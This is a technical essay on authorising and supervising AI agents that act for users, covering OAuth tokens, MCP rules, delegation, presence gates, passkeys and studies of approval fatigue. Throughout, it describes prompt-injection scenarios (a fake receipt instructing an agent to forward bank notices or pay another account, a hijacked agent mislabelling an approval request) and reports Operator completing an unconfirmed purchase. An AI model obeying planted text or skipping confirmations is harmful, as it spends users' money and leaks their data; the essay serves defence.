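| 1 | Phone company | Pay the user's own bill | One payment, up to the amount due | 5 minutes |
| 2 | Webmail | Search and read messages | 20 messages | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Expense site | Create claims | Six claims | 10 minutes |

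The agent pays the phone bill first, although the user mentioned it last. The software then discards the payment token before the agent opens the inbox. If the inbox contains a fake receipt naming another phone account, the agent can no longer pay that account. The receipt also can't make the agent forward mail, because no token permits sending.

Without the limit of 20 messages, the webmail token would allow 600 requests in ten minutes, at one request a second. The errand needs one search and six messages. Even 20 messages could include bank notices, and planted text could make the agent copy a notice into an expense claim, where the employer would see it. The tokens would also be valid if the agent claimed for the fake receipt or entered a wrong date.

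The user might see a consent screen for each of the three services at the start, compared with six approval requests from SOPGuard or 21 from SPIDES during the work. But consumer sites may offer no such interface, and then the agent goes back to the browser and its cookies. If slow webmail makes the errand take twelve minutes instead of ten, the tokens expire when the agent has filed perhaps four of the six claims.

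## Keeping long tasks running, and naming the agent in the token

The errand with six receipts finishes before a ten-minute token expires, but if the user asks for three years of receipts, the agent might work for four hours. When a 15-minute token expires during that time, the service rejects the next request. The agent's software can then stop with the work half done or send the user back to the login page, which would happen 15 times in four hours at each service. To avoid both, the software needs a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens without asking the user.

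A missing refresh token often goes unnoticed at first. Arcade.dev, which builds software for connecting agents to services, describes the usual pattern. The user signs in, the first call works, and the user closes the laptop. By the next morning the access token has expired, the software cannot renew it, and the tool fails.

### Refresh tokens and standing access

The issuer normally provides both tokens when the user logs in and consents. The agent's software sends the access token to the webmail with every call, but sends the refresh token only to the issuer, which returns a new access token. A compromised expense site therefore never receives the refresh token. The issuer can also refuse a renewal, so if the user cancels the agent's access, 15-minute tokens stop working within 15 minutes.

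The drawback is that the agent has standing access for as long as the refresh token lasts. If that is 90 days, a thief who copies the refresh token can obtain 8,640 consecutive 15-minute access tokens, and a hijacked agent can do the same through automatic renewal. Cutting the access token's lifetime to five minutes would not help against either.

Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent everything the user allowed the program to do. The paper requires issuers to assess the risk before giving a program a refresh token, and to tie the token to the permissions and services the user agreed to. It also recommends that a refresh token expire after a period without use. That helps with an agent the user has forgotten, but an agent that runs every night resets that period each time.

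For the four-hour job, the issuer could make the refresh token expire after five hours, or the agent's software could cancel it when the last claim is filed. Otherwise the agent can still read the user's mail the following week.

### Rotation and the detection of reuse

A program on a company's server can prove its identity with a secret of its own, and the issuer then accepts the refresh token only from that program. A program that people install on their own computers can't keep a built-in secret, because everyone who installs it has a copy. For these programs, which OAuth calls public clients, Lodderstedt and colleagues require either sender-constrained refresh tokens or rotation. Rotation works like this:

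1. The agent's software presents refresh token A. The issuer returns a new access token and refresh token B, and marks A as used.
2. A thief who copied A earlier presents it.
3. The issuer sees a used token, so it knows that two parties hold copies. It can't tell which one is the thief, so it cancels B.
4. Neither party can renew any more, and the user has to log in again.

If the thief presents A first, the agent's software becomes the one with a used token, and the result is the same.

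Rotation detects a theft only if both the agent and the thief try to renew. While the agent is renewing every 15 minutes, the issuer detects the theft within about 15 minutes of the thief's first use. If the agent has finished its task and never renews again, the thief can continue undetected until the refresh token reaches the issuer's limit. Rotation also doesn't help against a hijacked agent, because only one party is using the token.

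Legitimate software can also trigger the alarm. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards. In its March 2020 mailing-list thread *First Draft of OAuth 2.1*, the developer Pedro Igor Silva reported that a web application had trouble with rotation when several requests tried to renew at once. The fix added complexity and slowed the application down. An agent that splits three years of receipts among several parallel copies of itself could hit the same problem. If two copies present token A at the same moment, the second request looks like theft. One component should therefore do all the renewing.

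### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to services. A service offers its functions, such as searching messages, through an MCP server, and the agent's software calls them as an MCP client. MCP's *Authorization*, in the revision of 28 July 2026, sets out how clients obtain and use tokens. Most of the rules on theft and misuse are in MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). In both documents, "must" is binding, "should" allows exceptions for good reason, and "may" leaves the choice open.

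| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Issuers give out short-lived access tokens | Should |
| Issuers rotate refresh tokens for public clients | Must |
| Clients and servers store tokens securely | Must |
| Clients name the server they want a token for | Must |
| Servers reject tokens issued for another service | Must |
| Servers never pass a client's token on to another service | Must |
| Clients add `offline_access` to request a refresh token | May |

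The rule on short lifetimes gives no number, so an issuer can decide what counts as short. On rotation, MCP is stricter than Lodderstedt and colleagues, who accept sender constraint as an alternative. But MCP makes authorization optional. Under MCP, servers that communicate with the client through a direct local channel are also meant to take credentials from their environment instead, so these rules don't cover a tool that runs on the user's computer with a password in a settings file. MCP also builds on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft when Hardt (2026) published a new version of *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* in September.

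The rule on `offline_access` came from Dawson's (2026) proposal, *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*. OAuth has no standard way for a program to request a refresh token, but OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, added a scope for this called `offline_access`. Dawson noted that major MCP clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't requesting it because they had no way to check whether the issuer supported it, so users had to log in repeatedly. Under the new guidance, a client may add the scope if the issuer's published settings list it, but must not assume that the issuer will grant it.

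Dawson rejected the simpler option of always issuing refresh tokens because some programs can't store them safely. However, the issuer relies on each program's own description of what it can do. Dawson acknowledges that a malicious program could lie in this description to obtain long-lived access, and suggests that issuers also check the program's reputation or the domain it comes from.

The guidance should mean fewer logins but more agents with standing access. It doesn't link requests for `offline_access` to the length of the task, so a client could request a refresh token for a ten-minute task as easily as for a four-hour one.

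### Asking for more permission mid-task

Agents often can't know at the start what a task will require. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes tasks that need extra privileges as new information turns up. Suppose one hotel's email says that the guest must reply to get a receipt, and the agent's token permits only reading mail. MCP handles this with what it calls step-up authorization:

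1. The agent tries to send a reply. The mail server refuses with the error `insufficient_scope` and names the missing permission, say `mail.send`.
2. The client adds `mail.send` to the permissions it has already requested and sends the user to the issuer to approve the combined list.
3. If the user approves, the client gets a new token and tries the reply again. It should give up after a few attempts.

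A server that refuses a request should list every permission the operation needs, because listing them one at a time would send the user back to the issuer repeatedly.

Under this procedure an agent's permissions grow during a task, the reverse of Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, and an attacker can exploit that. If the agent tries to follow an instruction in a fake receipt to forward the user's bank notices, the server refuses and the client requests `mail.send`. A user who remembers that one of the hotels wanted a reply might well approve, because the scope identifies the type of action but not the recipient. The procedure is still safer than granting `mail.send` at the start, because the user gets a chance to notice the problem, but repeated requests make people less careful.

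If an agent needs more permission while the user is away, it has to wait for approval. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting the refresh token carry broader permission than the access token issued with it, and adding a field that tells the client about it. The client could then obtain `mail.send` in the middle of a task without another approval. Keeping the access token narrower would limit what a thief could do with it, but would do little to restrain a hijacked agent, because the agent's software could obtain the extra permission whenever one of the model's actions required it.

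Where the user approves also matters. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), engineers from companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business, hold that a click in the agent's own window is not authorization. The agent has to turn the click into a decision by the issuer, for example by having the issuer notify the user's phone. They concede that the existing standard for such notifications, in which a program starts the process, is a poor fit for approvals in the middle of a task. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a working-group meeting on 3 June, record some debate about whether late approvals belong in the application instead.

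### Keeping refresh tokens in a vault

A token vault is a separate service that stores refresh tokens so the agent never holds them. When the agent needs to search the webmail, it sends the search to the vault. The vault obtains a new access token, attaches it to the request, and returns the results. In a weaker version, the vault gives the access token to the agent's software and keeps only the refresh token.

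An MCP server can act as a vault. Since it must not pass on the agent's token, it needs a separate token to call the webmail on the user's behalf. It can get one through URL mode elicitation, which its designer describes in the Arcade.dev post. The server pauses the agent's call and opens a page in the user's browser, where the user logs in. The password and the resulting tokens go to the server without passing through the client or the model.

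Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to credentials, so that planted text can't make it reveal them. Software can meet that requirement without a vault by keeping tokens out of the text it sends to the model. The vault's extra benefit concerns the machine the agent runs on.

| What goes wrong | Refresh token on the agent's machine | Refresh token in a vault |
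|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the model reveal everything it has seen | Token safe if the software kept it out of the model's input | Token safe |
| An attacker copies the machine's files | Attacker gets the refresh token | Attacker gets only the credential for the vault |
| Planted text makes the agent request a harmful action | Action succeeds if the token permits it | Action succeeds if the token and the vault permit it |
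| An attacker breaks into the vault | No effect | Attacker may get every user's refresh tokens |

The credential for the vault needs its own limits. If it lasts for months and works from anywhere, a thief can use it much like a stolen refresh token, although the vault's owner can cancel it in one place.

A vault can also refuse requests. One that forwards searches but never outgoing mail would stop the fake receipt's instruction even if the webmail offered only one all-purpose permission. Without such rules, the vault attaches a valid token to whatever the agent sends. The attack on Comet worked the same way, using session cookies that the attacker didn't have to steal.

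### Putting two names in one token

A vault controls who holds the credential, but the webmail service may still be unable to tell the agent's requests from the user's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the service treats the agent as the user. In delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent, so the service can see that the agent is acting for the user.

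To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the issuer two existing tokens. The `subject_token` represents the user and the `actor_token` represents the agent. The software can also specify the target service and the permissions it wants. The issuer checks both tokens and, if its policy allows, returns a new one. A token for the expense site might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
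  "aud": "https://expenses.example.com/",
  "exp": 1796116500,
  "sub": "user-5821",
  "scope": "claims.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "receipts-agent"
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the user, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent. The user's own token can also include `may_act`, which records which agent may act for the user, so that the issuer can reject other agents.

If the receipts agent hands some of the work to a second agent, the next token names the second agent in `act` and nests the receipts agent inside that entry. The nested entry records the earlier agent, but Jones and colleagues forbid services to use it in access decisions, which may consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields. An expense site that limits the receipts agent to six claims would therefore have to apply whatever limit it has set for the second agent.

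An exchanged token also has no lasting link to the tokens it came from. If the user cancels the original, the new one may still work until it expires, which is a good reason to give it a short lifetime. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the token lasts a minute. They expect issuers to leave out the refresh token in most exchanges, but allow one where the program must continue after the user has left.

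Kasselman and colleagues use a simpler arrangement when an agent calls a service directly, with the agent in `client_id`, the field that already identifies the program, and the user in `sub`. They use token exchange when a request passes through several services, and recommend transaction tokens for steps inside a single service. These very short-lived tokens fix details such as the amount of a payment, so somebody who finds one in a log can't reuse it for a larger amount, though the agent's original request could still contain the wrong amount.

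### Drafts written for agents

Anyone can submit a proposal to the IETF as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Several recent drafts deal with agents, but none is a standard.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes that a program requesting a user's consent name the agent in a `requested_actor` parameter. The agent would then prove its identity with its own token before receiving access, and the access token would record the chain from user to program to agent. A service could start this process mid-task by refusing a request.

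The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth`, describes how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that the relationship between its parts was unclear. The working group has since adopted the draft.

The draft *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) gives every agent on a hosting platform an identifier that the platform can never assign to another agent. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards, including the `act` field, don't give issuers one consistent way to describe who is acting for whom.

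| Draft | Status |
|---|---|
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | Last revised 25 August 2025, expired 26 February 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Replaced by the working group's own draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` |
| Carleton | Published August 2026, expires 4 February 2027 |
| McGuinness | First version published 30 April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Parecki | Published 24 July 2026, expires 25 January 2027 |

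### What naming the agent makes possible

Once a service can tell the agent from the user, it can set different limits for each. The phone company might let the user pay any bill but limit the receipts agent to one payment of up to €60 a month. The expense site might let the agent prepare claims that only the employee can submit.

Naming the agent in the token also makes it possible to log its actions separately from the user's. Kasselman and colleagues require a tamper-evident record of the agent, the user it acted for, the service, the action requested, the decision, the time and any later cancellation. If an employer finds a duplicate claim for a hotel stay, the log would show whether it came from the employee's own session or from the agent. It would not show whether the agent was following the employee's instructions or instructions in a fake receipt.

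The user can also cut off the agent and stay logged in, because the issuer can cancel the agent's refresh token or block its identifier. If the agent shares the user's browser session, the only remedy may be to end the session for both. Access tokens that the agent already holds may still work after the cancellation, so Kasselman and colleagues want issuers and services to warn each other about cancelled sessions and suspicious behaviour. Services that receive a warning must stop accepting the affected tokens.

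All of this works only if services issue such tokens and act on the names in them. In the receipts errand, the webmail, the expense site and the phone company probably have separate token issuers, so the user would have to revoke the agent's access in three places unless one vault held all three refresh tokens.

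## Requiring a person to be there

A token that permits one payment of up to €60 works whether or not the user is present. A presence gate blocks an action unless a person is there at that moment. It is meant to stop unattended actions, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Presence is a weaker condition than it sounds, and people often confuse it with three others. The table shows how they differ when an agent is about to pay the user's phone bill.

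| Condition | What it means for the phone bill | What software can record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is there | A person is at a device when the payment goes through | A touch or key press |
| Someone is watching | A person sees the payment page as the agent works on it | Nothing directly, only signs such as which tab is in front |
| Someone approves this action | A person agrees to pay this amount to this account | A click on a prompt that gives both |
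| It is the right person | The person is the account holder | A password, PIN or fingerprint |

One of these conditions can easily hold without the others. A teenager at a parent's unlocked laptop is there, may be watching and may click "Approve", but doesn't own the account. An account owner might tap "Approve" in a taxi without having seen the page. To judge a gate, it helps to know what it measures, which component measures it, and whether the model can influence the result. If the model can, planted text that takes over the model may take over the gate too.

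### Controls that stop when a person lets go

Machines had presence gates long before software did. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205* allows a rotary blade to turn only while the operator holds or touches a control. The blade must stop within three seconds of release, even from top speed. Restarting it takes a second control or two separate actions, so squeezing the handle again is not enough.

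The mower's control detects a grip on the handle but not where the person is looking. It still protects the person's hands, because a hand on the handle can't be under the mower. The grip doesn't keep feet away from the blade, so the rule also requires shields to protect them.

Being at the screen does not by itself protect an agent's user from a wrong payment. The user has to notice the mistake and react in time, and an agent can press "Confirm" as soon as the page loads.

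### Keeping the tab in view

OpenAI applied the idea to its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025. The product's name does not refer to the person in charge of a session. The *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the launch, calls the feature watch mode. On certain websites, such as email services, the agent paused when the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task by coming back.

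In July 2025, OpenAI carried watch mode over to Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Watch mode now paused the agent when the user left the ChatGPT conversation. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), published that October, the agent in the company's new browser would pause on specific sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

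Watch mode checked whether the right page or conversation was open and whether the user had recently done anything. The product's software ran these checks, so a model could not keep itself running by reporting that the user was watching. That protection assumes the software didn't count the agent's own clicks as user activity, which mattered in Atlas because the agent worked in the user's own browser. The system cards give examples of sensitive contexts but don't explain how the software recognised them. If a model made that judgement, planted text might have affected whether watch mode applied.

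OpenAI had reason to want a person watching the agent. In one of its tests, planted text was meant to make the agent fetch private information and leak it. The model behind ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the version of Operator built on o3. Those results are for the models without the other safeguards. The card also lists watch mode as a defence against the agent's own mistakes and harmful requests from users.

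OpenAI has retired the products that used watch mode. It has deprecated Atlas, and its *ChatGPT agent* page directs users to newer tools. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the replacement, a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers and keeps working after the user closes the laptop or turns off the phone. The browser pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation, and the page doesn't mention any requirement to keep a tab in view.

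OpenAI said in 2025 that it might revisit watch mode as other safeguards developed. In the new design, the cloud browser asks the user by default before it opens a new website. It also asks separately before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. The user can approve all of these from another room, whereas watch mode required them to watch.

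OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a second browser in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page, so the user can watch but doesn't have to.

### Handing the browser back

Some checks require the person to do the step themselves. OpenAI introduced Operator with a "takeover mode", in which it asked the user to take control when a page needed login credentials or payment details. Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed in this mode, so the password never reached the model.

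The cloud browser has a dedicated sign-in form for this. When ChatGPT reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the website's address before entering the password and any security code, which go straight to the cloud browser. ChatGPT sees neither the username nor the password.

A password handover tests whether someone who knows the password typed it. A hijacked model can't skip this step because the website checks the password before granting access. This is fairly good evidence that the right person is present, but only at the moment of login. The session lasts into later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so signing in to webmail on Monday may also satisfy the check for a task that runs on Thursday night.

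An agent can hand a purchase back to the user for the final step. When Google launched auto browse in January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini required the user to press the buy button when shopping. The user's click is then both the approval and the purchase. But if the shop has the user's card on file, nothing on its page distinguishes the agent's click from the user's. The requirement therefore works only if the agent's software blocks the agent from clicking the button or the model stops before doing so.

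### Chrome's confirmations

Chrome's design, as Parker set it out in December 2025, has three triggers for a confirmation, and different components control them.

The first is a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. Chrome checks each address against the list and asks the user before the agent opens a listed site. The model can't change the list, but a site's address is only a rough indication of whether an action is risky. Chrome could interrupt an agent that is only looking up a bank's opening hours, yet let one open the phone company's payment page without asking.

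The second trigger is a login with a password stored in Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the password, so the agent can't log in this way without the user's permission. That permission can last, in which case nobody has to be there after the first approval. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains how users can review and remove the sites they have allowed Gemini to sign in to automatically.

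The third covers purchases, payments, messages and other consequential steps. Here Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to finish. Google triggers its confirmations with a mixture of fixed rules and models, which have to recognise that a step is consequential. Google's help page lists submitting forms, sending communications and changing the user's data among the actions for which Gemini "aims" to ask, and says that Gemini "may" hand over the final step of a financial transaction. It also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and holds the user responsible if that happens.

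Google therefore tells users that monitoring their tasks is the most important protection. Its most expensive plan allows up to 200 tasks a day, with several running at once. Watching 200 ten-minute tasks one after another would take more than 33 hours.

### What a passkey reports

A passkey is a login credential made of two keys. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays with an authenticator, such as a phone, a laptop or a small security key. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that passkeys require a human gesture on every use. An agent therefore can't operate one by itself, which makes passkeys a natural way to check that a person is present.

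The standard behind them is WebAuthn, and the current version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), which the web's main standards body published in August. To log a user in, the site sends a random value, called a challenge. The authenticator waits for the user's gesture and then signs the challenge, the site's origin and some data of its own. That data includes two separate yes-or-no signals:

- **User present** means that someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it.
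- **User verified** means that someone also passed a check such as a PIN or fingerprint.

A touch alone therefore shows that a person is there, but not who they are. WebAuthn treats user verification, the stronger signal, as preferred by default, so a site that needs it has to set it to required. W3C also tells sites not to count the first verification from a new passkey as a login factor, because they have no reason yet to trust that device's check.

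Even a verified signal indicates only that the same user as before passed the check, not who that person is. Several people may count as that user if they know the PIN or have each enrolled a fingerprint on a family tablet.

The standard also defines user consent, which "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", but no signal shows whether the user consented. A gesture is often used to indicate consent, but the site receives confirmation only that the gesture took place.

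A passkey is the hardest of these checks for a model to influence, because the authenticator produces the signals that a user is present and the website checks the signature. A model can't touch a security key on the user's desk, but W3C also allows authenticators that are ordinary software on a general-purpose computer, and an agent that controls the whole machine might be able to operate one. Signing the origin stops a fake bank's site from using the real bank's passkey, but it doesn't help if a hijacked agent has opened the real bank's site, because the request is then genuine.

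Ganesan proposes two new signals for agents. One shows that the agent is acting within limits the user signed beforehand, and the other shows that a person approved this specific action. When the second is set, it must include the person's passkey signature over that action. Ganesan has not built a full implementation. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops passkeys, has formed a working group on the same problem, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The alliance's chief executive, Shikiar, lists phishing-resistant ways for users to authorise an agent's actions as the first of three aims.

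| Gate | What it measures | What checks it | Can a hijacked model affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch mode | Page or conversation open, recent activity | The agent's software | Not if the software ignores the agent's own clicks |
| Handover for a password | Someone enters the right password | The website | No, but it can use the session afterwards |
| Handover for a purchase | Someone presses the final button | The agent's software, if anything | Yes, if it can press the button itself |
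| Chrome's site list | Someone confirms before the site opens | Chrome | No |
| Chrome's password-manager permission | Someone allows the login, perhaps long ago | The password manager | No |
| Chrome's purchase confirmation | Someone confirms the step | A mixture of rules and models | Possibly, if a model fails to recognise the step |
| Passkey | A touch, and perhaps a PIN or fingerprint | The authenticator and the website | Not if the authenticator is out of its reach |

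### Where the signals mislead

Watch mode isn't a reliable test of attention, because the signals it uses, such as mouse activity and whether the agent's tab is in front, only partly depend on attention. A user who leaves the tab in front and reads the news on a phone counts as watching until the software marks them inactive, and moving the mouse now and then would probably prevent that. A careful user who follows every step without touching the mouse or keyboard might trigger the pause. Watch mode does establish that someone was probably close enough to intervene, which is better than having no one there.

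Suppose the agent's software sends a request to the user's phone, and the user approves it with a fingerprint from a train. The right person is present, at least at the phone, but hasn't seen the page the agent is working on. Whether that person has approved *this* action depends on who wrote the text on the phone. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an authenticator signs a challenge without displaying it, so the user sees whatever the approval page shows. If a hijacked agent writes "Pay phone bill, €42" above a request that pays a stranger's account, the signature is genuine but the user never agreed to that payment.

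European payment rules address this mismatch for remote payments. The approval code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must be shown both, and changing either makes the code invalid. A user paying the phone bill under those rules would see the correct details but might not read them. The rules cover only payments, so they would not help with an email or an expense claim.

The hardest case is a gate that depends on the model noticing that an action is sensitive. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before purchases and similar steps. On 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. ChatGPT agent scored 91% overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 100% for financial transactions. In another test, Operator made 13 errors on 100 typical requests run without safeguards. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient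 and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

If each of the six expense claims needed a confirmation and the misses were independent, an agent with a 91% rate would ask all six times in only about 57% of runs. The rate for payments is 100%, but OpenAI reports it as a test of mistakes, so it doesn't show how often planted text could persuade the model not to ask. An attacker's page might, for example, describe a purchase as a free trial. These scores count missed confirmations but not needless ones.

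Operator's best-known failure seems to have been of this kind. AARP, the American organisation for older people, says that Operator "went rogue" in February 2025 and spent $31 on a dozen eggs while the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing it. That wording suggests Fowler never confirmed the purchase. A rule outside the model that held every checkout request would have stopped it without anyone having to judge whether buying eggs was sensitive.

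### What watching costs

People delegate tasks to save time, but supervising an agent in watch mode uses up much of the time saved. If copying the receipts and paying the bill takes a person twelve minutes, an agent that needs ten minutes of supervision saves two minutes and some typing. When Operator came out, Sherwood News predicted that users would probably spend longer babysitting it than doing the task themselves, and Futurism made a similar complaint about having to sit and watch.

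Letting an agent work unattended is appealing. In MacStories' *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent*, the agent spent an hour in the background reading 33 issues of a members' newsletter without interrupting the writer. If watch mode had applied to that site, the writer would have had to stay with the conversation for the whole hour.

Handovers take less of the user's time but can fail in other ways. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that some websites blocked the login, and at other times the agent asked the writer to take over a window that had frozen. Signing in didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, one login went smoothly and another took several rounds of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Once signed in, the writer could use both sites from the Mac as well. The user's effort comes at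 the start, and the agent may then run alone for as long as the session lasts. But a stuck handover stops the whole task, and the user may not find out until they return. Futurism also quotes an Operator user who complained that the agent didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to.

### Gating only the phone bill

For the errand with the six receipts, a sensible user would gate the payment, the step that is hardest to undo, and little else.

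How much that check disrupts the task depends mostly on the order of the work. If the agent does the receipts first, it reaches the payment after about nine minutes, when the user may be away. The payment waits, and if the user comes back half an hour later, the phone company may have ended the session. A payment token with a five-minute lifetime would have expired if the software had requested it at the start.

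If the agent pays the bill first, the presence check appears within a minute or so of the request, while the user is probably still there. Checking the amount and the account takes a few seconds. As with the short-lived tokens, paying first also prevents a fake receipt from changing the account number. The user can then leave while the agent copies the receipts. Bills due while the user is away need some form of advance permission.

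Watch mode, as ChatGPT agent used it, would fit this errand badly. Opening the logged-in webmail would turn it on for the rest of the task. If the agent handled the receipts first, the user would have to watch for nearly all ten minutes. If it paid the bill first, the user would have to watch it handle the receipts, where mistakes are easier to undo, but the payment might go through unwatched unless the phone company's site also counted as sensitive.

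The protection also depends on who enforces the gate. Chrome would probably ask before the payment, but only if it recognised the step, because a phone company is unlikely to be on a list of banking and medical sites. A rule that inspects web requests, as the CELLMATE extension does, could hold the payment request and show the amount and account taken from it. The strongest check would be for the phone company to require a passkey with user verification for each payment. Its server would then refuse a payment without one, whatever software the agent used, although the company would also have to display the amount and account clearly.

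Even a perfect gate on the payment doesn't protect the rest of the errand. The agent could still file a claim for a fake seventh receipt, or follow instructions in that receipt and forward the user's bank notices from the webmail. Gating the expense claims as well would interrupt the user six times. Gating "Send" in the webmail would normally add no interruptions, because the errand never requires the agent to send an email. If a request to approve an email did appear, the user would have good reason to be suspicious, and the email would wait until somebody answered.

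## Whether people check what they are asked to approve

The controls so far leave their hardest decisions to the user, through pop-ups, consent pages and presence gates. Many people who study agents doubt that users answer carefully. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents ask for approval often.
2. Nearly everything they ask about is harmless.
3. People who keep seeing harmless requests learn to approve without reading.
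4. When a harmful request arrives, they approve that too.

Approving requests without checking them is usually called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic consider it a core vulnerability. The evidence that it is a vulnerability is stronger than the evidence that fatigue causes it, because people also approve many harmful requests before they have had time to tire.

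### Frequent requests, mostly harmless

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers using the company's coding agent make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Browser agents seem to ask users less often. SPIDES averaged under two requests per completed task on MicroNet, although the receipts task could need 21. But at that average rate, a user who ran the 200 tasks a day that Google's most expensive plan allows would get about 370 requests a day.

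Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These figures don't show that users are careless, because Anthropic's posts don't include the share of requests that were harmful. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. Some of them probably just want a different plan, but the gap suggests that people do object when asked about the whole task.

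### Do people learn to click yes?

Research on this habit predates agents. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people's response to a security warning weakened the second time they saw it and kept weakening with each repetition. In another study, 53% of participants clicked through warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords.

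*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study of more than 25 million modern browser warnings, which found that they protected users from malicious sites. In another study, 79% of participants turned back at a full-page warning, but only 13% heeded a warning that didn't block the page. Browsers show a full-page warning only when they suspect a problem, so the warning is a sign of possible danger. An approval prompt usually appears because of the type of action, whether or not anything is wrong.

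Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read agents' permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

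Approval fatigue predicts that drop. But about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on, when fatigue from the session could hardly explain it. The drop is also uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who saw it late were different people from those who saw it early, and perhaps worked faster and read less throughout. None of the testers had their own files at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval.

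### What supervisors miss

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people outside the software industry, who are more like the user with six receipts. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

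The 34 participants who answered a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of those seven actions. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 participants allowed and many may have welcomed. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32.4%. About a third let the agent read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

People notice much less when an attacker controls the agent and no prompt draws attention to the problem. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate, with a compromised agent to help. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output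 looked suspicious raised it to 25.0%. People with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than the rest. (The paper contains two different sets of group sizes, so the exact rates are uncertain.)

Supervisors miss ordinary mistakes too. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people with some skill in Python worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

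A visible failure made participants more alert, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is doubtful. Still, an agent that files five receipts correctly may well make its user less likely to notice that the sixth is wrong.

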